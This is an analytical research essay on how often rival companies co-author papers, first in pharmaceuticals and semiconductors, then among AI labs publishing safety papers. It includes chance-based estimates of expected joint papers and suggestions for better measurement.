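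An earlier version, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1997), measures performance as important patents per research dollar. *Product innovation success based on cancer research in the pharmaceutical industry* (McKelvey and Rake, 2016) describes these patents as those granted in at least two of the three largest markets, which were the United States, western Europe and Japan. This leaves out many minor patents, since a company is unlikely to pay for protection on two continents unless it expects an invention to be worth something. Dividing by research spending keeps a company from looking better just because it is bigger.

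The selection problem is serious here, because the well-connected companies also organised their research differently. Some of them promoted scientists partly on their reputation in the wider scientific community. Cockburn and Henderson say the most productive companies adopted this practice as drug discovery came to depend more on public science. A company that rewards publishing will probably attract better scientists, who write more papers with universities and find more drugs. So the joint papers may partly be a sign of a well-run laboratory.

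There is separate evidence that knowledge did pass from public laboratories to companies. Cockburn and Henderson traced the histories of the 21 drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992 that two industry experts had picked as the most important for medical practice. Only five came about with essentially no contribution from publicly funded research. The histories also show knowledge going the other way. For example, Merck's researchers exchanged information continually with public researchers while developing vaccines.

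Papers between rivals may not work in the same way. A university scientist gains prestige when a company uses their results, and normally has no competing drug to protect. A rival's scientist has reason to explain only as much as the joint project requires. A company could therefore learn less from a rival co-author than from a university one. It could also learn more, because the rival may know things about testing and manufacturing drugs that no university does. The results on public-sector partners don't help us tell which is the case.

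### Papers with partners of any kind

McKelvey and Rake come closer to testing joint papers between rivals, because they counted every organisation a company published with, including any rivals. They used 17,259 journal articles on 30 types of cancer and related conditions to map which organisations had published together. They then tested whether companies with more partners in 1998–2002 had more new cancer drugs approved in the United States in 2004–2008. The analysis covers 139 companies for which they had financial data.

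On average, a company had published with 6.7 other organisations, of which about 4.4 were academic and 0.2 were biotechnology companies. Any competing drug companies would be among the remaining two or so. McKelvey and Rake had checked by hand whether each company's main business was traditional drugs, biotechnology or something else, so they could have counted the drug companies separately. But they were interested in other partners, and their results don't separate the effect of publishing with a rival from the effect of publishing with any partner.

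In their statistical model, which controls for company size, research spending and region, each additional partner was associated with about 2.3% more new drugs. A company with one standard deviation more partners than average, or about 11 more, would be expected to have about 29% more new drugs. Both percentages are calculated here from the published coefficients. The association is only weakly significant, and it disappears when the model also controls for how many drugs of all kinds the company had introduced earlier.

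The number of biotechnology partners had no clear effect. McKelvey and Rake note that papers with biotechnology companies are rare, and suggest that these companies mostly supply methods and compounds without taking part in the published research. They also suggest that large drug companies had built up their own biotechnology expertise and no longer needed the partners.

#### Partners of partners

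In the cancer study, the number of indirect partners a company had was more strongly linked to new drugs than the number of direct ones. An indirect partner is an organisation that has published with one of the company's partners but not with the company itself. Companies had about 140 of these on average. A company one standard deviation above that average would be expected to have more than twice as many new drugs as an average company. The result held when McKelvey and Rake allowed for earlier drugs. They conclude that companies may benefit mainly from knowledge that reaches them through their partners, and less from the joint research itself.

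If that is right, two rival drug companies that each publish papers with the same university could learn from each other without publishing any together, much as chip companies could through imec.

However, the way McKelvey and Rake counted organisations gives good reason to doubt that interpretation. They treated hospitals as part of the university they belong to, so papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute count as Harvard papers. They also combined all the Max Planck institutes in Germany into one organisation. Two companies could therefore count as indirect partners because they worked with Max Planck institutes in different cities, even if the scientists at those institutes had never met. This counting makes the network look better connected than it was.

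Companies with many direct partners also tend to have many indirect ones. McKelvey and Rake put the two measures in separate models because they were so closely related, but separate models can't show which measure is responsible. A large company with a good cancer programme would have more of both kinds of partner.

#### Few drugs and long delays

New drugs were also rare, with only 10 of the 139 companies having a new cancer drug approved in the period, for a total of 13 drugs. The model's expected number of drugs is about 180 million times higher for traditional drug companies than for the others. A figure that large usually means that almost every success falls in one group, so the model can't give a sensible estimate of the difference. The results for partners depend on the same 10 companies, and one or two more approvals could change them considerably.

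The timing also makes it unlikely that the papers led to the discovery of the drugs. If a drug takes 12 to 14 years to reach patients, most of those approved between 2004 and 2008 were discovered between about 1990 and 1996. The papers date from 1998 to 2002, when many of the drugs would have been in development. Companies tend to publish with hospitals when they run trials, so a company may have had partners on its papers because it was already developing a drug.

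McKelvey and Rake did check for this kind of reverse effect, and found that companies with more cancer drugs approved in 1998–2002 did not go on to have more partners. But the check counted only approved drugs, so it could easily miss an effect from drugs still in trials in 2002. A stronger check would compare companies that had drugs at the same stage of testing in 1998, to find out whether those with more partners got more of these drugs approved.

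### Knowledge flows in drugs without joint papers

The best evidence that rival drug companies learn from each other comes from research that did not use joint papers. In *Scale, scope, and spillovers*, Henderson and Cockburn (1996) used internal records on individual research projects, provided by some of the world's largest drug companies. In a later review, they report that the study found a company's research productivity depended directly and significantly on what its competitors were researching. They give this as an example of one company's knowledge being useful to another.

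Project records are much better than company totals for tracing knowledge flows between rivals. A drug company works on dozens of diseases, and a competitor's research on asthma is unlikely to help with a cancer project. Project records let a researcher match each project to competitors' work on the same problem.

This evidence can't show how the knowledge moved. It may have come from a competitor's patents, a conference talk or a scientist who changed jobs. Some of the link may also reflect a shared opportunity. When academic research suggests new ways to treat a disease, as Laragh's did for high blood pressure, several companies are likely to start projects and do well at the same time.

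Furman, Kyle and colleagues (2005), in *Public & Private Spillovers, Location and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, write that economists broadly agree that knowledge spills over but know much less about how. Their data separated spillovers from public research from those from competing companies, and they also studied the role of distance. A test of joint papers would need the same separation, and would also need to distinguish competitors that had published with the company from those that had not.

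### How chip companies learned from IBM

Chip companies provide the clearest cases of learning from a rival, and here too the knowledge seems to have spread mostly in ways other than joint papers. Lim argues this from industry-wide totals and from the history of copper wiring.

Lim measured innovation by patents. IBM and AT&T did most of the industry's basic research, but many other companies also innovated, so he infers that they used outside knowledge without doing much basic research of their own. He suggests that a company may need only enough basic research to stay in touch with outside scientists, which he compares to a membership fee, and that doing more would not help it absorb more knowledge.

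Another possible explanation is that the other companies learned little from outside and were simply better at turning research into inventions. Lim considers this unlikely because they commonly wrote papers with universities and government laboratories. This is a fair reason to think they used outside knowledge, but it points to universities as the source at least as much as to IBM. The industry totals are therefore weak evidence about flows between rivals.

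The copper case is much stronger because Lim could trace particular ideas. Copper wiring needed skills that aluminium wiring had not, so it was possible to identify who had relevant experience. Lim collected 413 articles (1985 to 1997) and 216 American patents (1976 to 1999) on the technology. Several companies that had done little copper research began selling copper-based chips sooner than companies that had done more.

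According to Lim, the fast companies were better connected to SEMATECH, to universities with SEMATECH funding, and to other companies that already knew how to use copper. These connections gave them early information and a chance to hire people with the right skills. At first, a company had to do its own research to learn about copper. Later it could go to universities, and eventually it could ally with a competitor or an equipment supplier that already had the technology.

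By 1999 an industry survey had forecast that two-thirds of chip companies would have copper-based chips in full production by 2001 or 2002. IBM had kept much of its work on copper secret, but rivals caught up quickly. This suggests that a low rate of joint papers between chip companies would be poor evidence that they learned little from one another.

An analyst could use the copper articles for a small direct test, by finding those that two rival chip companies wrote together and checking whether those companies adopted copper sooner than others with similar experience. But there would be very few such articles. If rivals had written 3% of the 413 articles together, roughly the upper limit for the large drug companies, that would be about 12 articles. The real number is likely to be lower, because many of the 413 probably came from universities alone.

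Lim also mentions how Samsung, the South Korean chip maker, learned from American companies. According to Kim (1997), Samsung was closely connected with Micron, an American competitor, and set up a research outpost in Silicon Valley to hire engineers, including Korean-Americans with doctorates from leading American universities. Hiring gave Samsung access to what these engineers knew without either company having to publish anything.

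Lim cites Melissa Appleyard's 1996 study of how knowledge passes between chip companies, which found that public sources are important in the industry. If engineers can learn a good deal from a rival's published work, a company that co-authors papers with that rival has less of an advantage over everyone else. A test of joint papers might then find a small effect even where a lot of knowledge was moving between companies.

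### Alliances and rivals' use of published science

Research alliances are closer to joint papers than hiring is, because two companies have agreed to work together. In *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer* (1996), David Mowery, Joanne Oxley and Brian Silverman used patent citations to measure how much partners' technologies overlapped and how that changed with the alliance. Partners that set up a jointly owned company transferred more knowledge than partners that relied on a contract. But in many alliances, the partners' technologies grew further apart.

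This second result shows how a patent test could go wrong. Suppose two chip companies agree that one will develop the wiring and the other the transistors, and each uses the other's work. Each now patents in a narrower area, so their patents overlap less than before. An analyst who expected learning to make companies more alike would miss this flow of knowledge.

In *Exploring scientific publications by firms* (2020), McKelvey and Rake studied the opposite direction in the drug industry, from alliances to papers. Using cancer research again, they found that companies with research alliances with drug companies were more likely to publish in prestigious journals. One of their explanations is that a partner's money and equipment allow more repeated experiments and checks. But the alliances did not lead other researchers to cite the papers more, which is some evidence against McKelvey and Rake's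 expectation that partners would help spread a company's findings.

Neither result isolates what a joint paper adds to the flow of knowledge between rivals. Companies can have either an alliance or a joint paper without the other. The study of papers in prestigious journals also included biotechnology companies, for which a drug company may be a customer or partner rather than a rival. A useful next study would compare rivals that already had an alliance and published together with those that had an alliance but did not. Both groups would then have alliances, although companies in more open alliances would still be more likely to publish together.

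Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, studied about 800,000 company papers from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own patents drew on it and less when rivals' patents did. Rivals could use these papers without having helped to write them, and the companies that did the research seem to have regarded that use as harmful.

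A joint paper might harm a company less in this respect, because the rival has to contribute something in return. To test this, someone could separate the papers that companies wrote with rivals from those they wrote alone, and compare how much research the companies did after rivals' patents cited each kind.

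## How often do rival AI labs publish safety papers together?

Since 2023, researchers at two or more of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have co-written at least four AI safety papers. Three argue a position and one reports experiments. The true number is probably higher. Several teams have built large datasets of recent safety papers, but none seems to have published a count of those co-written by rival labs.

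### Conference papers

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) describes the broadest dataset, the AI Safety Research Tracker. The tracker covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers based on their titles and abstracts. Three-quarters of these safety papers come from 2025 and 2026, so any rate calculated across all of them mostly reflects those two years.

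The creators then searched the full text of the safety papers for organisation names. They found authors from Google DeepMind on 107 papers, from OpenAI on 74 and from Anthropic on 51. These totals use full counting.

Unlike the drug companies' totals, the labs' totals don't give an upper limit on joint papers, because the published results don't include the number of distinct papers in the combined total of 232. The three totals are consistent with any share of joint papers from zero to 100%. For example, if Google DeepMind had written 65 papers with OpenAI and 42 with Anthropic, and OpenAI and Anthropic had written 9 together, every paper would be joint and the totals would still be 107, 74 and 51.

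A share that high would be surprising, but the example shows how little we can learn from the totals. If no paper included all three labs, one joint paper would make the share 0.4%, five would make it 2.2%, and ten 4.5%.

The creators have published their data files and code, so someone could probably do the count fairly quickly. They estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations. If it missed each lab's name independently, it would find both names on 81% of papers by two labs and the one name on 90% of papers by a single lab. The share of joint papers would then be about a tenth too low, a smaller difference than adding or removing one joint paper would make.

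The labs often contribute to research that others lead. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, led 48 papers, more than any lab. (The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too low, because the classifier was more willing to name a university or non-profit as the leader than a company.)

This suggests that joint papers can come about without any agreement between labs. If a student has one mentor at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind, and all three sign the paper, it counts as a joint paper between rivals, even if the two mentors hardly dealt with each other. An analyst using these data should therefore report papers led by a lab separately from those led by a university or fellowship.

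The tracker also leaves out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It probably covers joint experiments better than joint position papers, since it lists only 26 papers on policy and governance.

### Are the labs insular?

*What holds AI safety together?*, a student paper, examines 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the most papers in the collection but ranked well below the leading universities in centrality. The paper concludes that the labs were "surprisingly insular".

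They ranked institutions by eigenvector centrality, which gives an institution a high score if it publishes with other institutions that have high scores. If $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between institutions $i$ and $j$, the score $x_i$ satisfies

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that is the same for every institution. A paper that a lab writes alone adds nothing to the lab's score. A lab that writes many papers alone can therefore have a large output and a low score, as these labs do.

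The score doesn't count joint papers between labs. A lab could raise its score by writing with Stanford and Berkeley without ever writing with a rival. The students also found that institutions were barely more likely to publish with their own type than random mixing would predict. (The assortativity was 0.087, where 0 means random mixing and 1 means that institutions publish only with their own type.) So the labs seem insular in that they publish a lot alone, but that doesn't show how often they choose each other when they collaborate.

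Readers of the post objected mainly to the choice of papers. The students had started from landmark papers and expanded the collection by hand, following researchers online and checking it against four expert reading lists. One reader pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and guessed that similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. He also suspected that these programmes made universities look more central than they are, because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed this was possible, since fellows might list the university where they are studying. Another reader objected that the collection reflected one community's canon.

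The students replied that a keyword search would have distorted the results in a different way, because the field is fragmented and spans several disciplines. They plan to repeat the analysis on a larger collection.

The hand-picked collection could overstate or understate how common joint papers between rivals are. A statement signed by several labs attracts attention, so it is more likely to be included than an ordinary paper. But the collection may also miss many fellowship papers, which could have mentors from different labs as coauthors.

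The collection seems to favour papers with long author lists. It has about nine distinct authors per paper, compared with 3.2 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which studies a much larger set of papers. Part of the difference comes from size, because the same people reappear more often in a larger set. The larger study doesn't settle how often rival labs publish together, since it maps individual authors and compares safety research with ethics research. It also drops everyone with only one paper, which leaves 4,564 authors, or 22% of the total. That makes sense for finding communities, but it would weaken or erase a link between two labs that depended on people with only one safety paper.

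### Earlier reviews

*TAI safety bibliographic database* covers about 360 papers from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that work on the safety of very advanced AI, including DeepMind and OpenAI. It includes a matrix that shows, for each pair of organisations, the fraction of one's papers that were also associated with the other.

These fractions are not rates of joint papers, because the database also links a paper to funders named in its acknowledgements. A paper by DeepMind staff and a university researcher with a grant from OpenAI would count as a link between the two labs. The period also ends before Anthropic was founded.

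A later review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them by research approach. In a discussion of the review, *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, one of the reviewers said it had missed some papers because they searched only by keywords in titles or links on the companies' websites.

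Searching company websites probably makes joint papers look more common than they are, because a paper by two labs can appear on either site. Suppose each lab's website lists half of its papers, chosen at random. The search would find half of the papers by one lab but three-quarters of the papers by two labs, so the share of joint papers would be about 50% too high.

The largest study of company output is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It classifies 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, of which 383 came from the companies. It reports "surprisingly little" co-authorship between the companies and the universities, but not how often the companies wrote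 with each other.

The study divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to their share of the authors, so the company totals don't show how many papers were joint. A paper by two OpenAI researchers and two Anthropic researchers adds half a credit to each company's total, or one credit combined. A paper by four OpenAI researchers also adds one credit to the combined total.

The undivided totals don't help either. The 383 company papers and 795 university papers add up to exactly 1,178. Taken literally, this would mean that no safety paper had authors from both groups, which is hard to believe for more than a thousand papers. More likely, Strauss and colleagues either counted joint papers once in each group or assigned each to a single group. Subtracting 1,178 from the sum of the two groups would then give zero however many joint papers there were.

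Removing duplicates may also have hidden some joint papers. OpenAlex, the main database they used, had no papers listed under Anthropic, so they added papers from Anthropic's website and then deleted repeated titles. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote a paper together, OpenAlex might credit it to Google and the website version to Anthropic. Deleting either version could leave the paper credited to only one lab.

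The three collections differ so much in size that the same number of joint papers would give very different rates.

| Collection | Companies | Period | Their safety papers | Share if one were joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 3 | 2019–2026 | up to 232 | at least 0.4% |
| IAPS review | 3 | January 2022–July 2024 | 80 | 1.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 5 | January 2020–March 2025 | 383 | 0.3% |

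### Joint position papers

The datasets don't count joint papers, so the best evidence comes from the author lists of individual papers. Three position papers have authors from at least two of the three labs. The table gives the lab authors by their affiliation on each paper.

| Paper | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | Authors elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, May 2023 | Shevlane, Farquhar, Phuong, Marchal, Ho, Hawkins, Kim, Gabriel, Bolina, Dafoe | Leung, Kokotajlo | Clark | 8 |
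| *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, July 2025 | Dafoe, Emmons, Jenner, Krakovna, Lindner, Nanda, Phuong, Shah, Dragan, Legg, Orr | Chen, Farhi, Madry, Pachocki, Baker, Zaremba | Benton, Hubinger, Mikulik, Perez, Roger | 19 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, September 2026 | none | Pachocki | Clark, Korinek | 19 |

The earliest is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which argues that AI developers should test whether a model could cause extreme harm and whether it would be inclined to. The first and last authors worked at Google DeepMind. The eight authors from elsewhere came from universities and non-profits, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

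The second paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), is about the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. It recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect other people's ability to monitor that reasoning. The paper has 41 authors, 22 of them at the three labs. One of the two first authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the other at Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Each lab had one of the three senior authors, which suggests that the balance was deliberate.

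*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses what could happen if AI systems took over most AI research, and what governments should do about it. The first and last authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the University of Cambridge. Only three of the 22 authors are from the labs, and one of those, Anton Korinek, lists the University of Virginia before Anthropic. The paper could count as safety research because it deals with the risk of losing control of AI systems, but a review of technical research would probably leave it out.

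People outside the labs led two of the three papers, much as imec and SEMATECH gave rival chip companies a place to work. But signing a position paper takes far less cooperation than sending engineers to a shared laboratory.

The links between labs also vary in strength. The link between Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the 2025 paper has a strength of 4.2 under the formula in *What holds AI safety together?*, because it joins 11 authors from one lab with 6 from the other. The link between OpenAI and Anthropic in the 2026 paper has a strength of 1.1. Jakub Pachocki is the only OpenAI author on the 2026 paper, which would not count as a joint paper among the three labs without him.

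Four lab employees each signed two of the three papers. Allan Dafoe and Mary Phuong signed the first two for Google DeepMind, Jack Clark signed the first and third for Anthropic, and Pachocki signed the second and third for OpenAI. The 38 lab signatures on the papers therefore come from 34 people. Daniel Kokotajlo also signed two of the papers, but he had left OpenAI for the AI Futures Project by the second, so matching each author to a single employer would misclassify him on one of them.

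The number of rivals depends on which companies are included. The 2025 paper also has authors at Meta and Amazon, and including those two companies would raise its number of rival pairs from three to ten. The 2026 paper has an author at Microsoft. Amazon and Microsoft are hard to classify because they develop AI models but have also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI and supply them with computing power.

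#### What the position papers reveal about cooperation

Researchers from rival labs can write a position paper together without their employers collaborating. Korbak and colleagues state that their paper represents their individual views and not necessarily those of their institutions. The labs presumably didn't object to their staff signing it, but that takes less cooperation than agreeing to share work.

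Co-authors from rival labs can also write a joint paper without disclosing anything private. Chan and colleagues argue that much of the information governments need about automated AI research exists only inside the companies. Three of the paper's authors worked at two of those companies, but its automation figures for Anthropic come from Anthropic's public reports, which any rival could read. One is Anthropic's estimate that its AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026.

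These papers could still help ideas move between labs, because their authors had to agree on a text and may have talked about more than they published, but the papers themselves contain no sign of this.

They are also easy to miss in a search. Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model", "transformer" or "foundation model". None of the three position papers has any of these search terms in its title or abstract. Two of them also appeared too late for the study. The third, from 2023, falls within the study period, but the search would have found it only if OpenAI or Anthropic had also listed it on its own website.

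### Joint experiments

Working on experiments together requires more cooperation than agreeing on a recommendation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) is an experimental paper on the security of language models, with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to its note on contributions, different authors ran different sets of experiments, and two people helped with "cross lab collaboration and organization". This is good evidence of deliberate cooperation, because nobody would need to organise work across labs if the paper listed several labs only because an author had changed jobs.

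Readers can't tell from the note how the cooperation began. Two authors proposed the problem and wrote the initial version, and three others independently suggested a similar idea. An analyst would have to check where each author worked at the start to find out whether the labs planned the project or the researchers already knew each other.

An important older example is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They trained software using people's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behaviour, and developers later used the same basic approach to train chatbots. Strauss and colleagues include the paper among the research that helped bring OpenAI's and Anthropic's work to prominence. A count that starts in 2019 or later would miss it, although it may have mattered more to the companies' products than all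 the later position papers.

These two examples show that rival labs can run experiments together, but not how often they do. Neither came from a search of a complete list of the labs' papers, and famous papers are easier to find than obscure ones. A student's paper with one mentor at each of two labs could easily be missed. Dividing the four papers since 2023 by the 232 in the conference totals would also be wrong, because position papers often appear only as preprints and may not be in the conference collection.

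### The OpenAI–Anthropic evaluations

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of a shared safety-testing project. Each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). One aim was to show how competing labs could work together on safety, but the companies published separate reports rather than a joint paper.

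In the closest case from the drug industry, Merck and Novartis each tested kidney markers on rats in their own studies and then co-authored papers. OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the other's product and published separately. A count of joint papers would therefore include the drug companies' cooperation but miss the labs'. The labs arguably did something more unusual, because a company that invites a rival to look for faults in its product gives that rival a chance to publish embarrassing results.

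Through the project, OpenAI and Anthropic could also learn how their models performed on tests that the other company had designed. Each company could then use the results to improve its models or its own tests.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes as a possible weakness that the companies tested only models they had already released. Neither company therefore had to show a competitor an unreleased product. Testing before release would have revealed more about each company's plans and given the developer a chance to fix problems before the public used the model.

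The conference tracker would miss the project's two reports because the companies published them on their own websites. Strauss and colleagues include research posts from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their rules would probably count the reports as two single-company papers. The collaboration would then slightly lower the share of papers written jointly by rivals, because it would add two papers to the total and none to the joint count.

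## Is the AI labs' rate high or low by the standard of drugs and chips?

Nobody can yet tell whether rival AI labs write joint safety papers more or less often than rival drug companies write joint papers. The 15 large drug companies had at most about 1.6 times as many joint papers as expected by chance. For Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, about seven joint safety papers would be expected by chance at the main conferences, but nobody has published the actual number. Even that number would probably be too small to show whether the labs differ from the drug companies. There is no published rate for chip companies.

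The expected counts and ratios below are new calculations from published totals. The studies that supplied the totals did not compare the industries.

### The drug companies against chance

To estimate how many joint papers two companies would have by chance, we multiply their paper totals and divide by the number of papers in the field. Rafols and colleagues estimate that the 15 companies produced about 4% of the papers in their field. The companies published 160,841 papers, so the field would have about 4 million. Pfizer and Merck, the two largest publishers, would have about 126 joint papers by chance, and Novo Nordisk and Boehringer Ingelheim, the two smallest, two or three. All 105 pairs together would have about 3,120.

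The companies had between 2,216 and 5,115 joint papers, so the ratio is between 0.7 and 1.6. It would be 1.4 if the average joint paper had 2.2 of the companies on it, and 1.1 if the average were 2.5.

(These ratios count each joint paper once. Counting pairs of companies would turn 1.6 into a lower limit, because a paper by four companies adds only three to the gap between the totals but contains six pairs. Counting papers keeps a few huge collaborations from dominating the result.)

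The ratio also depends heavily on the size of the field. The 4% comes from the 350 journals in which the companies published most. The companies probably had a smaller share of other journals, so the field may be larger than 4 million papers. But Rafols and colleagues put the share for 1995 at 5%, which would imply a smaller field.

| Companies' share of the field | Papers in the field | Expected joint papers | Highest possible ratio |
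| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 8.0 million | 1,560 | 3.3 |
| 4% | 4.0 million | 3,120 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 3.2 million | 3,900 | 1.3 |
| 8% | 2.0 million | 6,250 | 0.8 |

The companies may have sought each other out in the widest of these fields, but they published together less than expected by chance in the narrowest. The highest possible ratio drops to 1 when the field contains about 2.5 million papers, and an analyst could easily reduce it to that size by leaving out journals on subjects that few of the companies study.

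Duplicate records would have the opposite effect. If the upper limit on the rival share is really 4.7%, as one of the study's notes could imply, the ratio could be as high as 2.4.

### The AI labs against chance

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives 107 safety papers for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic, out of 2,328.

| Pair | Calculation | Expected joint papers |
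| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI | 107 × 74 / 2,328 | 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 107 × 51 / 2,328 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 74 × 51 / 2,328 | 1.6 |
| All three pairs | | 7.4 |

To match the drug companies' highest possible ratio, the labs would need about 12 joint papers. But if their names appeared on papers entirely by chance, the count would be from 3 to 13 about 95% of the time. If the labs' true ratio were 1.6, the count would fall in that range about two times in three. This dataset is therefore probably not enough to distinguish a true ratio of 1.6 from chance.

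A very low or very high count would still be informative, as the ranges for some possible counts show.

| Joint papers found | Ratio | 95% range for the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.2 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.7 to 4.2 |

Finding no joint papers would put the labs below even the drug companies' lower limit of 0.7, and finding twenty would put them just above 1.6. Distinguishing a ratio of 1.6 from chance four times in five would require an expected count of about 25, and so three to four times as many papers as the tracker has now.

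The tracker missed about 10% of affiliations, but this should not change the ratio, because random misses would lower the expected and observed counts by the same proportion. Combining the years is also a fairly small problem, although the field grew from 9 papers in 2019 to 999 in 2026. If the labs' share of the field had been twice as large up to 2024 as afterwards, the expected count would be 8.3 instead of 7.4.

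The choice of field matters far more. About 600 of the safety papers have a link to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list. If the field is those 600 papers, we would expect 29 joint papers by chance, so twelve joint papers would give a ratio of 0.4. If the field is all 55,794 papers at the three conferences, we would expect 0.3 by chance, and twelve would give a ratio of 39.

This is a serious problem for the comparison with drugs, because the two fields were defined differently. The drug field includes every paper in whole journals, many of them on subjects the companies don't study, while the AI field includes only papers that a language model selected by subject. A narrower field lowers the ratio, so if both industries had a ratio of 1.6, the AI labs would probably be more willing to publish together than the drug companies.

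### Why the raw shares mislead

Comparing the labs' share of joint papers directly with the drug companies' 3.2% would be misleading, because chance predicts a different share for each group. The drug companies' share is well above the 1.9% that chance predicts for them. For the labs, a 3.2% share would mean about seven joint papers, almost exactly what chance predicts.

A group of three has far fewer pairs than a group of 15, but each lab is on a much larger share of its field's papers. The three labs are on 4.6%, 3.2% and 2.2% of the safety papers, whereas the average drug company is on about 0.3% of the papers in its field. The larger shares raise the rate of joint papers expected by chance more than the smaller number of pairs lowers it. Chance would predict that 3.3% of the three labs' papers are joint, compared with about 0.5% for the three drug companies with the most papers (Pfizer,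 Merck and GlaxoSmithKline).

The ratio corrects for these differences in size, but not for differences in subject. The drug total includes everything the companies published, from chemistry to clinical trials, while the AI total includes only safety papers. If rivals are more willing to share safety research than product research, the comparison favors the labs for a reason unrelated to how open they are in general.

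The counts also cover different kinds of publication. Rafols and colleagues counted letters, notes and reviews as well as articles, and a joint letter takes much less work than a joint experiment. The AI tracker counts only papers accepted at three selective conferences, so it may miss most joint position papers.

Team size can raise the ratio even when no company prefers another. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, of which 100 are large collaborations. Companies A and B are each on 20 of the large papers and 30 of the other 900. They have 50 papers each, so the usual formula predicts 2.5 joint papers. But chance alone would give them 4 among the large papers and 1 among the rest, for a total of 5 and a ratio of 2.

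Large drug trials involve many hospitals and often several companies, which could partly or fully explain why rival drug companies share more papers than chance would predict. AI safety papers also vary in size, but nobody seems to have compared the two fields. An analyst with the full records could correct for size by calculating expected counts separately for papers with few, several and many organisations.

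### Safety papers against safety papers

A fairer comparison would set AI safety papers against drug-safety papers. An analyst could repeat the search for the 15 companies and keep only papers on toxicity and side effects. To separate subjects, Rafols and colleagues suggest using the Medical Subject Headings that the PubMed database attaches to papers. The field would then be all papers with the same headings, which is much closer to how the AI tracker defines its field.

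If one in 20 of the companies' papers were about safety, and each company had the same share of safety papers as of the whole field, chance would predict about 156 joint papers. That should be enough to estimate the ratio to within about 16%. The period should extend past 2009, because the papers on the kidney tests came out in 2010. The analyst should also calculate the ratio with and without papers from consortia.

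For the AI labs, the analyst would need to count joint papers in the tracker's files and in a wider collection that includes preprints and company reports. Existing lists would need to be checked for missing papers. A reader commenting on *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a think tank's review of company safety papers, reported that one of its public files missed about half of Google DeepMind's papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The reviewers replied that the file contained a language model's first attempt at sorting the papers, which they had later corrected by hand. Papers missing at random would have little effect on the labs' rate of joint papers, but a list that missed joint papers more often than others would make that rate look too low.

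### Safety papers against the labs' other papers

A researcher could also compare the labs' safety papers with their papers on other subjects. This would hold constant much of what separates AI from drugs, including patents, company culture and the speed of the market. If the ratio were higher for safety, the labs would seem to make an exception for safety. If the ratio were the same, their joint safety papers would just reflect how AI researchers normally work.

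The tracker lists the 53,466 conference papers that are not about safety, but its creators searched for organisation names only in the safety papers. A similar search of the rest would allow a comparison between papers from the same conferences and years.

An older source, *Who is leading in AI* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), covers 66,175 distinct AI papers, including preprints, by 23 companies from January 2010 to June 2023. It credits each paper to every company on it, so its records should show which companies published together. Cottier and colleagues added 82 OpenAI papers by hand because they found so little on the company in their main database, and Anthropic was too new to include. The data would therefore be more useful for estimating a general rate among large technology companies than for estimating the three labs' rate. The paper also treats DeepMind as separate from the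 rest of Google, so an analyst would have to combine the two first.

For a wider set of companies, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* points to a ranking of the ten companies with the most AI safety articles, and lists Google with Carnegie Mellon and Stanford among the largest producers across all types of organization. Company totals would help estimate how many joint papers to expect, but someone would still have to count the actual joint papers.

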